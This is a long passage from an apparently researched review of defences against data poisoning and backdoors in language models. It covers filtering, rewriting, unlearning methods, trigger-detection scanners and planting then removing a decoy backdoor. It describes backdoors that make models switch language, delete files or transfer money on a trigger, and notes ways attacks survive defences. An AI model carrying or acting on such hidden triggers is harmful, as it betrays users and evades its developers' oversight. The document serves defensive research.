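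A developer who finds poison in the code data can therefore switch off the code module and train a replacement on 50 billion cleaned tokens, a twentieth of what the public model needed. Until the replacement is ready, the model would be poor at programming, since the public model alone scored only about 1% on the coding tests. If the poison is in the public web text, the developer has no module to switch off, because the public model learned from that text and all the modules depend on it. This is a serious gap, because strangers can poison text from ordinary websites more easily than any other training data.

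A newer design allows the removal of what a model learned from a single article. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) gave each of about six million Wikipedia articles its own random selection of 100 neurons per layer from a pool of 8,000. Another 500 neurons were active for every article. Facts found in only one article tended to be stored in that article's neurons, where updates from other articles interfered less. Switching those neurons off made the model forget these facts about as thoroughly as retraining without the article, while facts that also appeared in other articles remained.

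That last property is useful for privacy and copyright, but it could be a weakness against poison. If 250 articles share a trigger, the model might store it in the common neurons, where switching off those articles would not remove it. Ghosal and colleagues didn't test this. Their models had only a billion parameters, and they leave open how to post-train such a model without losing the separation.

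### What training on filtered data achieves

*Deep Ignorance* gives the best evidence of what a full run on cleaned data can do. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological weapons removed. Each run took about as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter example above.

Their strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two words from a list of suspicious terms, which removed 8.42% of the main corpus. A gentler version, used only on the data for the last phase, passed such documents to a classifier for a further check. They estimate that running the classifier took less than 1% of the operations used in training. The whole filtering process took a larger share of chip-hours. It occupied 80 chips for a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, compared with roughly 16,000 for training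 at the speed assumed earlier.

The filtered models did no better than chance when judging possible answers to the dangerous questions one at a time. On unrelated subjects, they did as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as in models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of these suppression methods but had no effect on the filtered models.

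It is much harder to bring out the unwanted behaviour in a model that never saw the data than in one that learned the behaviour and then had it suppressed. This is a good reason to retrain when the developer can afford it. But the filter targeted weapons biology, which has a vocabulary that a word list can catch, while backdoor poison may be about anything. The filter could also miss a few papers without the model learning the whole field, whereas a few hundred missed documents can teach a model a trigger. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text.

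The experiments do suggest that developers can delete many harmless documents along with the poisoned ones without much harm to the model. The strict filter removed a twelfth of the documents, most of them probably harmless, with no measured loss outside biology. A developer who knew that poison had arrived through comment sections could remove every page that has one, which was 3.4% of pages in the crawl that Graf and colleagues searched. Deleting a whole category also removes poison that nobody has identified individually, which makes it easier to reach an identified fraction of 96%.

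### Rewriting the data that remains

A developer who can't tell which category the remaining poison is in can rewrite all the training data before retraining. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested this on fine-tuning data. For each training example, their program finds similar examples in a collection known to be harmless. It then gives the original and the similar examples to a language model, with instructions to write a safe version. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger or which examples are poisoned.

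They tried five kinds of backdoor on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% |
| Rewriting with safety instructions only | 40.2% |
| Rewriting with harmless examples as well | 30.7% |

The harmless examples helped even more against poison without a trigger, which makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests in general. One 8-billion-parameter model complied with 2.1% of such requests before poisoning and 72.0% after. Plain paraphrasing left the rate at 73.3%, but rewriting with harmless examples reduced it to 33.4%. On ordinary benchmarks, models trained on data rewritten this way did at least as well on average as models trained on the original data.

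The attack still works 30.7% of the time after rewriting, so rewriting can supplement the search for poison but not replace it. Halloran and Bhatt didn't test rewriting on pretraining data. Web pages are longer and more varied than fine-tuning examples, and a rewriter told to make everything safe might remove facts that a model should learn.

Rewriting would also add a different proportion of compute in pretraining. In one timed test, it increased the total running time by 38.5%, but the model trained on each rewritten example five times, whereas pretraining uses most documents only once. For the 260 billion tokens in the earlier example, having an 8-billion-parameter model read and rewrite every page would take about 40% as much compute as training the 13-billion-parameter model. Each harmless example it wrote for every page would add another 20% if the example were as long as the page.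 The share would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, because the compute needed for rewriting depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model being trained.

Rewriting could be most useful after the developer has deleted the poison that searches can find. In the worked example, 250 poisoned documents remained at that point. In the paraphrasing test by Graf and colleagues, at most 6.7% of pages kept their trigger, and at that rate about 17 of the 250 would still contain it. But most of the harmful answers in the 250 documents would survive.

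## Can unlearning remove known poison from a trained model?

Unlearning methods change a finished model directly, which takes far less computing power than retraining, but they do not yet remove poison reliably. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight methods, giving each one every poisoned example in the training data, and none matched retraining. In another study, one of the eight removed a simple backdoor from an image classifier with only a tenth of the poison identified, but it made the classifier less accurate and failed on another kind of bad data. Behaviour that a language model seems to have unlearned can also return after a little more training.

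### How the methods change a model

Every unlearning method starts from the trained model and a forget set, the data whose influence the developer wants to remove. Here, the forget set is the poison the developer has found. Researchers call the rest of the training data the retain set.

The simplest method is to continue training on the retain set and hope that the model forgets the poison. Each step is an ordinary training step:

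θ ← θ − η ∇L(retain set)

Here θ is the model's parameters, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is a small step size. One variant adds random noise to each step. Two others use less computation and change only the last few layers of the network. One trains those layers further, and the other resets them and trains them from scratch.

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set instead:

θ ← θ + η ∇L(forget set)

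Each step makes the model worse at predicting the poisoned examples. The loss has no upper limit, so too many steps can ruin the whole model. NegGrad+ therefore also lowers the loss on the retain set. Pawelczyk and colleagues weighted the retain set at 0.999 and the forget set at 0.001. SCRUB, a related method, pushes the model's answers away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close to the original's elsewhere.

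Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) needs no training steps. It measures two values for each parameter: F, how sensitive the loss is to that parameter on the forget set, and R, the same sensitivity on the other data. If F is more than α times R, SSD multiplies the parameter by λR/F, or leaves it unchanged if λR/F is above 1. The developer chooses α and λ. If α is 10 and λ is 1, a parameter with R = 2 is changed only if its F is above 20. With F = 80, SSD multiplies it by 2/80, which reduces it to 2.5% of its original value. With F = 5, it stays the same.

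A fourth approach, used in an early version of gradient ascent, is to save every update during training and later reverse the ones that used the forget set. Pawelczyk and colleagues consider this infeasible for large models because it takes so much memory. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained for 143,000 steps, the updates would fill about two petabytes at two bytes per number.

A developer could save most of that space by keeping occasional copies of the model and a log of the data order, then recomputing only the updates that involved poison. Reversing those updates would still be inexact, because every later update started from parameters the poison had already changed and would have been different in a clean run.

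### Eight methods against four kinds of poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the methods on two models. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model with 355 million parameters, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative.

| Poison | Model | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Image classifier | The model misclassifies one particular picture |
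| Backdoor | GPT-2 | The model gives wrong answers about reviews that contain the word "Disney" |
| Indiscriminate | Image classifier | The model becomes less accurate in general |
| Gaussian noise | Both | None, apart from a trace that researchers can measure |

Each method could use up to 10% of the compute of the original training. That would be 1,400 chip-hours for the 13-billion-parameter model whose retraining takes 14,000, and about 35 million for Grok 4, so even 10% would be expensive for the largest models.

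The methods did best against indiscriminate poison. The table shows the classifier's accuracy when 1,250 of its training images were poisoned.

| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 69.62% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.24% |
| Further training on the retain set | 86.69% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.80% |
| Resetting and retraining the last layers only | 43.26% |
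| Gradient ascent | 10% |

Further training on the retain set recovered 87% of the lost accuracy. This makes sense, because indiscriminate poison causes mistakes on ordinary pictures and ordinary training examples correct them. The two methods that change only the last layers left the classifier worse than before, probably because much of the damage was in earlier layers. Gradient ascent reduced the classifier to guessing among ten classes.

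Further training did little against the targeted poison or the Gaussian noise. Gradient ascent weakened both in the image classifier but lowered its accuracy by well over ten points, and it brought no similar improvement in GPT-2. The variant with added noise in its training steps removed the Gaussian noise from the image classifier best, but on GPT-2 it failed to remove the Gaussian noise and lowered accuracy by about ten points. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that worked on one model or kind of poison will work on another.

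The poison in these tests made up 1.5% to 2.5% of the image data, a far larger share than 250 documents in a web corpus. The effect of that much poison may be harder to remove, so the results don't establish how well the methods would work on a poisoned language model. The targeted attack also worked on only about 30% of the target pictures, so the researchers could test unlearning only on that 30%.

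### Measuring what is left

The Gaussian noise made it possible to detect traces of the poison too faint to affect the model's answers. Pawelczyk and colleagues added different random noise to each of 750 training pictures and kept a record of it. After training, they computed how the loss on the clean version of each picture would change if its pixels changed slightly. They then compared this gradient, *g*, with the noise they had added, ξ:

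score = (*g* · ξ) / (ε × length of *g*)

Here ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model never trained on the noise, the scores average zero with a standard deviation of 1. If it did, the loss tends to fall in the direction of the noise, which makes the average negative.

In one run, the average score was −0.346 before unlearning and −0.234 afterwards, so about two-thirds of the trace remained. A shift of −0.234 is almost undetectable in a single picture, but the average of 750 independent scores has a standard error of about 0.04, which puts the remaining shift about six standard errors from zero.

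The usual check for unlearning, a membership inference test, would have missed this. In its simplest form, the test labels an example as training data if the model's loss on it is low. Most of the methods did well on this test, but that is weak evidence that they worked, because the test could barely identify the training pictures even before unlearning.

The noise test shows whether an unlearning method completely deletes the influence of data, but not whether a model is dangerous, since the noise was harmless by design. It also requires the exact noise and the clean originals, which nobody has after a real attack. A developer could add harmless noise to some training data in advance and later use it to compare unlearning methods, but would still have to test the trigger to find out whether a backdoor is gone.

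### Why the effect outlasts the text

Poison teaches the model a general rule through many examples, so making the model forget the examples may leave the rule in place. For instance, gradient ascent on Gaperon's poisoned passages would make the model less likely to produce the French sentences in them, but the model might still switch to French when the Latin words appeared in a new document. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) calls this kind of effect a derived capability, meaning one that extends beyond the examples that produced it.

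Suppressing a model's exact wording tends to leave the content behind. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which gradient ascent stopped a model from giving the answer it was supposed to forget. The model gave paraphrases instead, because lowering the probability of one sentence had raised the probability of others with the same meaning.

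After unlearning, a model's loss on the forget set should match that of a model trained without that data. That loss differs from case to case, so a high loss isn't a reliable sign of success. A model retrained without some ordinary pictures of cats will still recognise them, because it has learned about cats from the other pictures, while a model retrained without any cat pictures will get them wrong.

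Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why poison is hard to remove. The first is that poison moves the parameters further than the same amount of ordinary data does, so undoing its effect takes more steps. In a small linear model, they needed 3,200 clean examples to match the shift caused by 1,000 poisoned ones.

The second explanation is that poison shifts the model in a direction that training on clean data barely corrects. In a model with two parameters, where clean examples affect only the first and poison has changed only the second, further training on clean examples would never correct the second. In the linear model, the change needed to undo the poison was almost at right angles to the steps that clean data produced. If this also holds for large models, an unlearning method has to use the poisoned examples, because clean data contains too little information about what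 to undo.

This evidence comes from an artificial dataset with 1,000 features, of which only the first 50 varied much in the clean data, so poison could act in many directions that clean examples barely affect. Language models are far more complicated, but the explanation fits the finding that some backdoors survive post-training on clean examples.

### When the developer has found only part of the poison

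Pawelczyk and colleagues gave each method all of the poison, but a developer will rarely have all of it. Goel and colleagues defined corrective unlearning for this case, in which the forget set contains only some of the bad data. A method succeeds if it restores correct answers on the affected inputs, such as pictures with the trigger, without lowering accuracy on other inputs.

Besides retraining, they tested four unlearning methods on the classifier with 500 poisoned images. Retraining had failed even with 80% of the poison identified, because the missed images were still in the retain set. Methods that trained further on the retain set did badly for the same reason.

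SSD removed the backdoor when only 50 of the 500 poisoned images had been identified. It never trains on the retain set, so the missed images can't reinforce the backdoor. But it lowered the classifier's accuracy on other pictures by an average of 8.94 percentage points, from 90.52%. On CIFAR-100, the drop was 3.25 points.

SSD failed completely on the other kind of bad data, the swapped cat and dog labels. To find out why, Goel and colleagues calculated the ratio of each parameter's importance to the forget set to its importance to the other data. This ratio was as high as about 800 for a few parameters with the backdoor, but never reached 200 with the swapped labels. The backdoor seems to depend on a small number of parameters that SSD can shrink, while the confusion between cats and dogs is spread through the network.

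This may also explain why SSD removed a backdoor here when given 10% of the poison but failed in the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues when given all of it. The poisoned pictures here all shared a single feature, a white patch in the corner. The poison in the other tests was small changes spread over each picture, and Pawelczyk and colleagues think their attacks were harder to undo. An attacker who expected a developer to use SSD could try to spread the effect over more parameters. Goel and colleagues didn't test attacks designed with the unlearning method in mind.

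In a test where a model classified medical scans as showing cancer or not, SSD again worked with little of the poison identified. SCRUB also worked, because when there are only two possible answers, moving the model away from the wrong one leads it to the right one. SCRUB wouldn't have this advantage with a language model, which has many possible answers.

All of these results assume that the identified examples are a random sample of the poison. Goel and colleagues imagine a developer who inspects a random part of the training data and finds some bad examples. That isn't realistic when 250 poisoned documents are scattered among billions. A developer will mostly find the ones that are easiest to spot, which may share a website or an obvious phrase. If the rest use a different trigger, a method that learns only from the found documents is unlikely to remove that trigger from the model.

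### Potion and REM

Some of the researchers who developed SSD later refined it into Potion. With SSD, the developer has to guess how many parameters to change. Potion changes a few, checks how many of the poisoned examples still get the attacker's labels from the model, and repeats with more parameters until that number is low enough. Stopping there limits the damage to the rest of the network.

Its developers tested it on image classifiers with between 0.2% and 2% of the training data poisoned. They varied how much of the poison had been identified, from a single image to all of it.

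| Method | Average share of poison healed | Average loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the identified poison | 40.68% | Not compared here |
| SSD | 83.41% | 5.68% |
| Potion | 93.72% | 1.41% |

Retraining did so badly on average because in many cases most of the poison remained in the data. If all the poison were identified, retraining would still be the best method.

Potion is much less useful against bad data that has no common pattern. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) compared unlearning methods while varying how much of the bad data had been identified and how regular it was, meaning how much the bad examples had in common. Pictures with the same trigger and the same wrong label are highly regular. Pictures of cats and dogs with their labels swapped are less regular, and random labelling mistakes have almost nothing in common.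 Potion did well on the triggers but failed on the less regular cases, in which no small group of parameters is responsible.

Regularity also explains why partial cleaning helps more against labelling mistakes than against a backdoor. The model can relearn the whole rule from a few remaining pictures with the trigger, whereas random mistakes left in the data affect little besides the mislabelled pictures themselves.

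Schoepf and colleagues designed REM to work in all of these cases. It first adds new, untrained neurons to the network. Using only the forget set, it then removes as much of the poison's effect as it can from the original part. It trains the enlarged network on the rest of the data, directing the effect of any missed bad examples into the new neurons, and finally switches those neurons off. Ghosal and colleagues similarly gave each Wikipedia article its own neurons in their model, but a developer can add REM's neurons after finding the poison.

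The tests of REM covered random mistakes, swapped classes and a backdoor, each with ten different fractions of the bad data identified, from 10% to 100%. They used two kinds of network and two sets of small pictures, CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers. REM was the only method that did well, or as well as the other methods, in every part of this range.

REM and Potion would need considerable changes to work on a language model. In an image classifier, each picture has one correct label, so it is clear what the model should output once the poison is removed. A language model's developer would have to decide what the model should write after the trigger, perhaps by comparing its output with that of an older, clean model.

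The compute REM needs is another obstacle. The image classifier that Pawelczyk and colleagues used was trained for 100 passes through its data, so one pass took a hundredth of the training compute. Pretraining uses most documents only once, so a full pass through the corpus would take about as much compute as training the model again. A developer would have to use a small sample of the corpus instead, and nobody can tell from the image tests whether that would be enough.

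### Removing data or removing a behaviour

Researchers use "unlearning" for two goals, and a method can achieve one without the other. Triantafillou and colleagues propose using "untraining" for making a model behave as if it had never trained on the particular examples in the forget set. They keep "unlearning" for making it behave as if it had never trained on any example of the behaviour that those examples represent. Yoon and colleagues also want to separate the two goals, but they reserve "unlearning" for the first.

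| Goal | Triantafillou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the influence of particular data | Untraining | Machine unlearning |
| Remove a whole behaviour | Unlearning | Suppression, editing or another more specific term |

Untraining aims to produce the model that retraining without the forget set would have produced. That is what a person who asks a company to delete personal data wants, but a developer who has found poison usually needs to remove the backdoor itself. The two goals coincide only if the developer has found all of the poison. If the forget set is incomplete, even a perfectly untrained model may still have the backdoor, just as a retrained model might.

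A membership inference test on the identified documents can show at best that the model has lost their influence. The backdoor may still work because of poisoned documents that nobody found. To judge an unlearning method in cases of poisoning, Yoon and colleagues recommend measuring the harmful behaviour itself, which for a backdoor means the attack success rate.

Removing a behaviour is harder to define, though, because a handful of examples can fit several descriptions. Someone who found only the French passages in Gaperon's data might conclude that the behaviour to remove was switching to French after three particular words, which would leave the German trigger untouched. Defining the behaviour as any switch of language might damage a model that is supposed to be bilingual. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete forget set doesn't determine which behaviour it represents.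 They leave open how many examples a method needs, and when a developer would do better to look for more.

### Forgotten behaviour can come back

Several experiments suggest that unlearning often hides what a language model has learned without erasing it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) had a 6-billion-parameter model unlearn a set of scientific abstracts and computer code. All six of their main methods lowered the model's accuracy on this material and did only modest damage elsewhere. They then fine-tuned the model once on the same material. With two of the methods, this brought accuracy back to about 77%, compared with 78.9% before unlearning.

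Xu and colleagues sorted the results by whether the forgetting damaged the rest of the model and whether further training could reverse it. Developers want forgetting that is permanent and harms nothing else, but the researchers found this exceptionally hard to achieve and identified only one case that seemed to qualify. Stronger unlearning, with larger steps or up to 100 successive requests, could make the forgetting permanent, but it often ruined the model's other abilities.

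Fine-tuning on the forget set is a severe test of poison removal. Anyone who has the poisoned documents and can train the model could plant the backdoor again even if unlearning had worked. It matters more whether the behaviour returns by accident, during training on unrelated data. Xu and colleagues found that unrelated data also restored forgotten material, though more slowly than the forget set did. O'Brien and colleagues found that Wikipedia text had a similar effect on one suppression method.

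Compression can have the same effect without any training. Developers often store a model's parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The LessWrong post *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* describes experiments in which storing an unlearned model's parameters in 4 bits each restored a substantial part of the removed knowledge. The removed behaviour may therefore return in a compressed release even if the developer's tests on the full model showed that it was gone.

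These experiments concerned knowledge and memorised text, so they don't show how often a backdoor would return. A behaviour that depends on a few parameters might be easier to remove permanently. Still, a developer who has used unlearning on a backdoor should repeat the trigger tests after every later round of training and on every compressed version of the model.

Suppression may still be enough for a hosted model, which runs on the company's own servers and which users reach only by sending prompts. Outsiders can't compress such a model, and they can train it only if the company offers fine-tuning as a service. Yoon and colleagues accept that preventing a model from producing certain output is often enough when the application requires nothing more. A company that knows the trigger can also reject prompts that contain it, without changing the model.

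They object that a method may work only on the kinds of prompt used to test it. Paraphrasing a question, or asking it in another language, has often brought back supposedly forgotten answers. Backdoors can also respond to variations on their triggers, so a filter that blocked only the file paths found in the *Agentic Backdoors* poison would have let other working triggers through. If the model is hosted, the company can correct such a filter as soon as someone notices the gap. Once people have downloaded a model, the company can no longer control what prompts they send or what training they add.

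## Can a backdoor be removed when its trigger is unknown?

A backdoor can sometimes be removed without knowing its trigger. In experiments, training a language model to ignore one trigger often disabled other backdoors in the same model. A developer who knows only that a source was poisoned can therefore plant a harmless backdoor and remove it, in the hope that this also removes the attacker's. Looking for the attacker's trigger first, in both the suspect documents and the model, is still worthwhile, because without it the developer can't be sure that the removal worked.

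### Guessing the trigger from suspect documents

Phrases that are common in the bad source and rare elsewhere are the obvious candidates for the trigger. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) describes a removal method built on this idea. The method groups training examples by how the model represents them internally and treats small, tight groups as suspect. It takes the words, phrases or sentence structures that are unusually common in those groups as the likely trigger.

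The program then adds the likely trigger to copies of clean examples and trains the model to treat each copy like its original. Training minimises

loss = error on clean examples + 1.0 × difference in predictions + 0.1 × difference in internal activity + 0.05 × change in parameters.

The two differences are between each clean example and its copy with the trigger. The last term keeps the parameters close to their starting values.

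Gradient ascent, by contrast, only makes the attacker's answer less likely, so probability shifts to other answers. Suppose a trigger makes a classifier label every news story as sport. After gradient ascent, the classifier may label the same stories as business. The measured attack success rate is then zero, but the trigger still determines the answer. Chapagain and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on text containing the trigger and compared it with that of a model retrained on clean data.

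The tests covered five models of up to 7 billion parameters, three classification tasks and three kinds of trigger. In 30 of the 45 combinations, the method came closer to the retrained model than the best rival did. In one test with film reviews, it was 0.36 percentage points away, compared with 12.10 for the rival. In the worst result, one model was still 31.7 points away on news stories when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of a phrase.

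These tests were easier than searching a web corpus. The attacks poisoned 10% of the examples outside the attacker's chosen category, which probably made the poisoned groups easy to find. A few hundred documents among billions might not form a recognisable group, although they might within a single bad source. Chapagain and colleagues did not measure how much of the poison their program found, so it is unclear whether the failures came from a wrong guess about the trigger or from the removal. They also tested only classification, where the model chooses from a short list of answers.

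### Recovering the trigger from the model

If the documents don't reveal the trigger, investigators might be able to recover it from the model, because language models memorise some of their training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that uses this memorisation to look for triggers.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. A backdoored model often responds by writing out a poisoned training example, trigger included. The scanner does this with 510 different settings, looks for strings that keep recurring in the output, and cuts them into candidate triggers. It then puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a real trigger:

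- The model pays little attention to the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt.
- The model's output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs from what the model would normally write.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough. It detected 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, a scanner with a 21% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of raising none.

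The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that activated the backdoor but looked nothing like the original trigger.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that its scanner needs the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and may miss other kinds. The scanner also needs a way to recognise bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, and other behaviours might need their own.

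A bigger limitation for poisoned web text is that all the backdoors in these tests came from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning examples begin with a user's turn, so prompting a model with the marker that opens that turn is a natural way to make it reproduce them. Gaperon's poisoned passages are ordinary web text, and the models saw each one only once, so the same marker might not make a model reproduce those passages.

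### Triggers with a meaning

A trigger can also be a subject or a situation, with no fixed wording for a scanner to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted a backdoor that made a model quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user was effusive about Harry Potter. They tested one of their backdoors for the memorisation that Microsoft's scanner depends on and found only weak signs of it.

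Their own method starts with a clean public model and trains it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on thousands of other prompts and rank those prompts by how much the models' internal activity differs.

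For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Prompts that came close to the trigger without setting it off scored 3.7 standard deviations above. These near misses are useful because a developer's test prompts may touch on the right subject even if none contains the trigger. However, the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts related to the triggers because they thought any large collection would contain such prompts. A trigger made of three unrelated Latin words has fewer related prompts, so the method might have less to find.

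Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the developer knows the bad behaviour but not its trigger. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produce the behaviour, then tried to work out what those changes mean. This recovered the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to write out its own trigger.

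Finding the part of a model that recognises a trigger does not always provide a way to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch to French or German when triggered. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate patterns. Some patterns distinguished prompts with the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the language switch. Blocking certain other patterns suppressed the switch.

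### Removing one backdoor can disable others

If the search for the trigger fails, the developer has to attempt the removal without it. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether removing one backdoor from a language model affects the rest. They used six models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, and gave them eight backdoors:

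| Kind of behaviour | The two backdoors |
|---|---|
| Language | Continue in French, or in German |
| Mood | Describe something positive, or something negative |
| Fixed sentence | Write "MY NAME IS BOB", or "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
| Letter case | Write only in capitals, or only in small letters |

Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words. To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary web texts, with the trigger inserted into 1% of them. They left the text after the trigger unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. This took 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens. By the earlier rule for estimating compute, that is about three chip-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters.

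In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. A control run with the same amount of clean text and no triggers did not weaken any of the backdoors, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the effect.

The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly. They still worked almost every time after the researchers removed a backdoor of another kind, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader mechanism in the model than the other behaviours do. An attacker who wants a model to produce one particular command or link would plant something close to a fixed sentence.

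### Measuring how similar two removals are

To explain why some removals spread and others don't, Bouger and colleagues compared where each one changed the model. Take the French backdoor as the target. They gave the model prompts containing the French trigger and measured how far the activity of each internal component had moved after the French backdoor was gone. They did the same, with the same prompts, for a removal aimed at another backdoor, and added up the differences:

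distance = sum over all components of | average shift from one removal − average shift from the other |.

Suppose a model has three components, and removing the French backdoor shifts their activity by 5, 1 and 0. If removing the German backdoor shifts it by 4, 1 and 1, the distance between the two removals is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. A removal that shifts it by 0, 1 and 6 is at a distance of 5 + 0 + 6 = 11 from the French removal, so the German removal is much more similar.

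In the real models, a backdoor kept working until the distance fell below a certain level, and then its success rate dropped sharply. That level was about 300 for the French backdoor in the larger Llama model. The rank correlation between distance and remaining success rate, which would be 1 if the two always rose and fell together, was above 0.9 in that model and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model.

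The measure helps explain the results, but a developer can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone. Calculating it requires prompts that contain the trigger and a version of the model from which someone has already removed the backdoor. It also records only how much each component changed, so two removals that change a component by the same amount in different ways could appear identical.

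### Test models with poisoned pretraining data

The researchers planted most of these backdoors in finished models, with 50 steps of extra training. Gaperon is a more realistic test because its language backdoors come from poison spread throughout pretraining. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* shows one of the poisoned passages, which lists in English the groups that a meeting is meant for. The trigger follows the word "foundations", and the list then continues in French with schools and libraries.

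The UK AI Security Institute supplied the poisoned passages. According to *Gaperon*, the developers also planted 130 invented facts, which researchers could use to study false claims that a model repeats without a trigger.

Bouger and colleagues added their six other backdoors to two of the Gaperon models. In the larger model, removing either language backdoor also removed the other and weakened the small-letters backdoor, which came from later training. Removing the small-letters backdoor weakened both language backdoors. Removing one backdoor can therefore weaken another from a different stage of training.

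However, the two language backdoors are an unusually favourable case. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that the French and German triggers work largely through parts of the model that normally determine which language it writes in. Two backdoors that depend on the same parts are likely to disappear together. This case is therefore weaker evidence about whether an attacker's backdoor that does something unrelated, such as leaking a password, could be removed.

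*Apertus* (2025) describes another open model family whose developers also put harmless poison into the pretraining data to test whether its effect survives post-training. Unlike Gaperon's developers, they used very few examples. A small number is closer to what a real attacker might manage, so Apertus could be a useful second test for removal methods.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

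A developer who knows of no backdoor to remove can plant one and train the model to ignore its trigger. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, set up as an agent that could use email, files and bank accounts. The researchers first planted a backdoor to stand in for the unknown one, for example one that deleted files when the user was in Reykjavik. They then planted a second backdoor with a different trigger and action, and trained the model to ignore the second trigger.

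In 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. In the other cases, the original backdoor survived fully or in part, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action. This last outcome may be acceptable if the developer chooses a harmless action for the second backdoor, since the attacker's trigger would then do no damage.

The final step removed most of the remaining backdoors. When the researchers trained the model simply to continue the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, compared with 14 of 18 when they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse the harmful action. The first method lowered the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks by an average of four percentage points.

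An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. With two to four already planted, adding another as a defense erased only about 36% of the originals. Removing the added backdoor still brought the originals below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. When Huang and colleagues tried removing one of the original backdoors directly, as if the developer had discovered its trigger, this also cleared the others in 52 of 60 cases.

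After the backdoor was removed, one model no longer transferred money in response to the trigger, but the researchers could still find signs of the trigger in its internal activity. Other unlearned behaviour has returned after further training, though these signs don't mean that the backdoor would.

Planting and removing a backdoor would take little compute, about ten chip-hours in total for an 8-billion-parameter model with the settings Bouger and colleagues used. But the extra training can make the model worse. In their experiments, the 50 steps used for planting lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 74.7 to 70.0. They attribute the drop to the extra training on web text, not to the backdoors, but they report no run that trained the original model on that text without triggers. If they are right, a developer who used data more like the model's original training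 data might see a smaller drop.

### How far the results apply

The test backdoors may resemble one another more than they resemble an attacker's. Each of the eight main triggers in Bouger's study consisted of three rare words in the middle of ordinary text. A model that learns to ignore one of them may have learned to ignore any odd group of three words, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

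Bouger and colleagues tried one different form of trigger, a row of ten owl emojis that prompted positive text. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor, while removing the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. We can learn little about the form of the trigger from this result, because the pair was a poor choice. They suggest that a letter-case backdoor, which interacted more strongly with the French one, would have been a better test.

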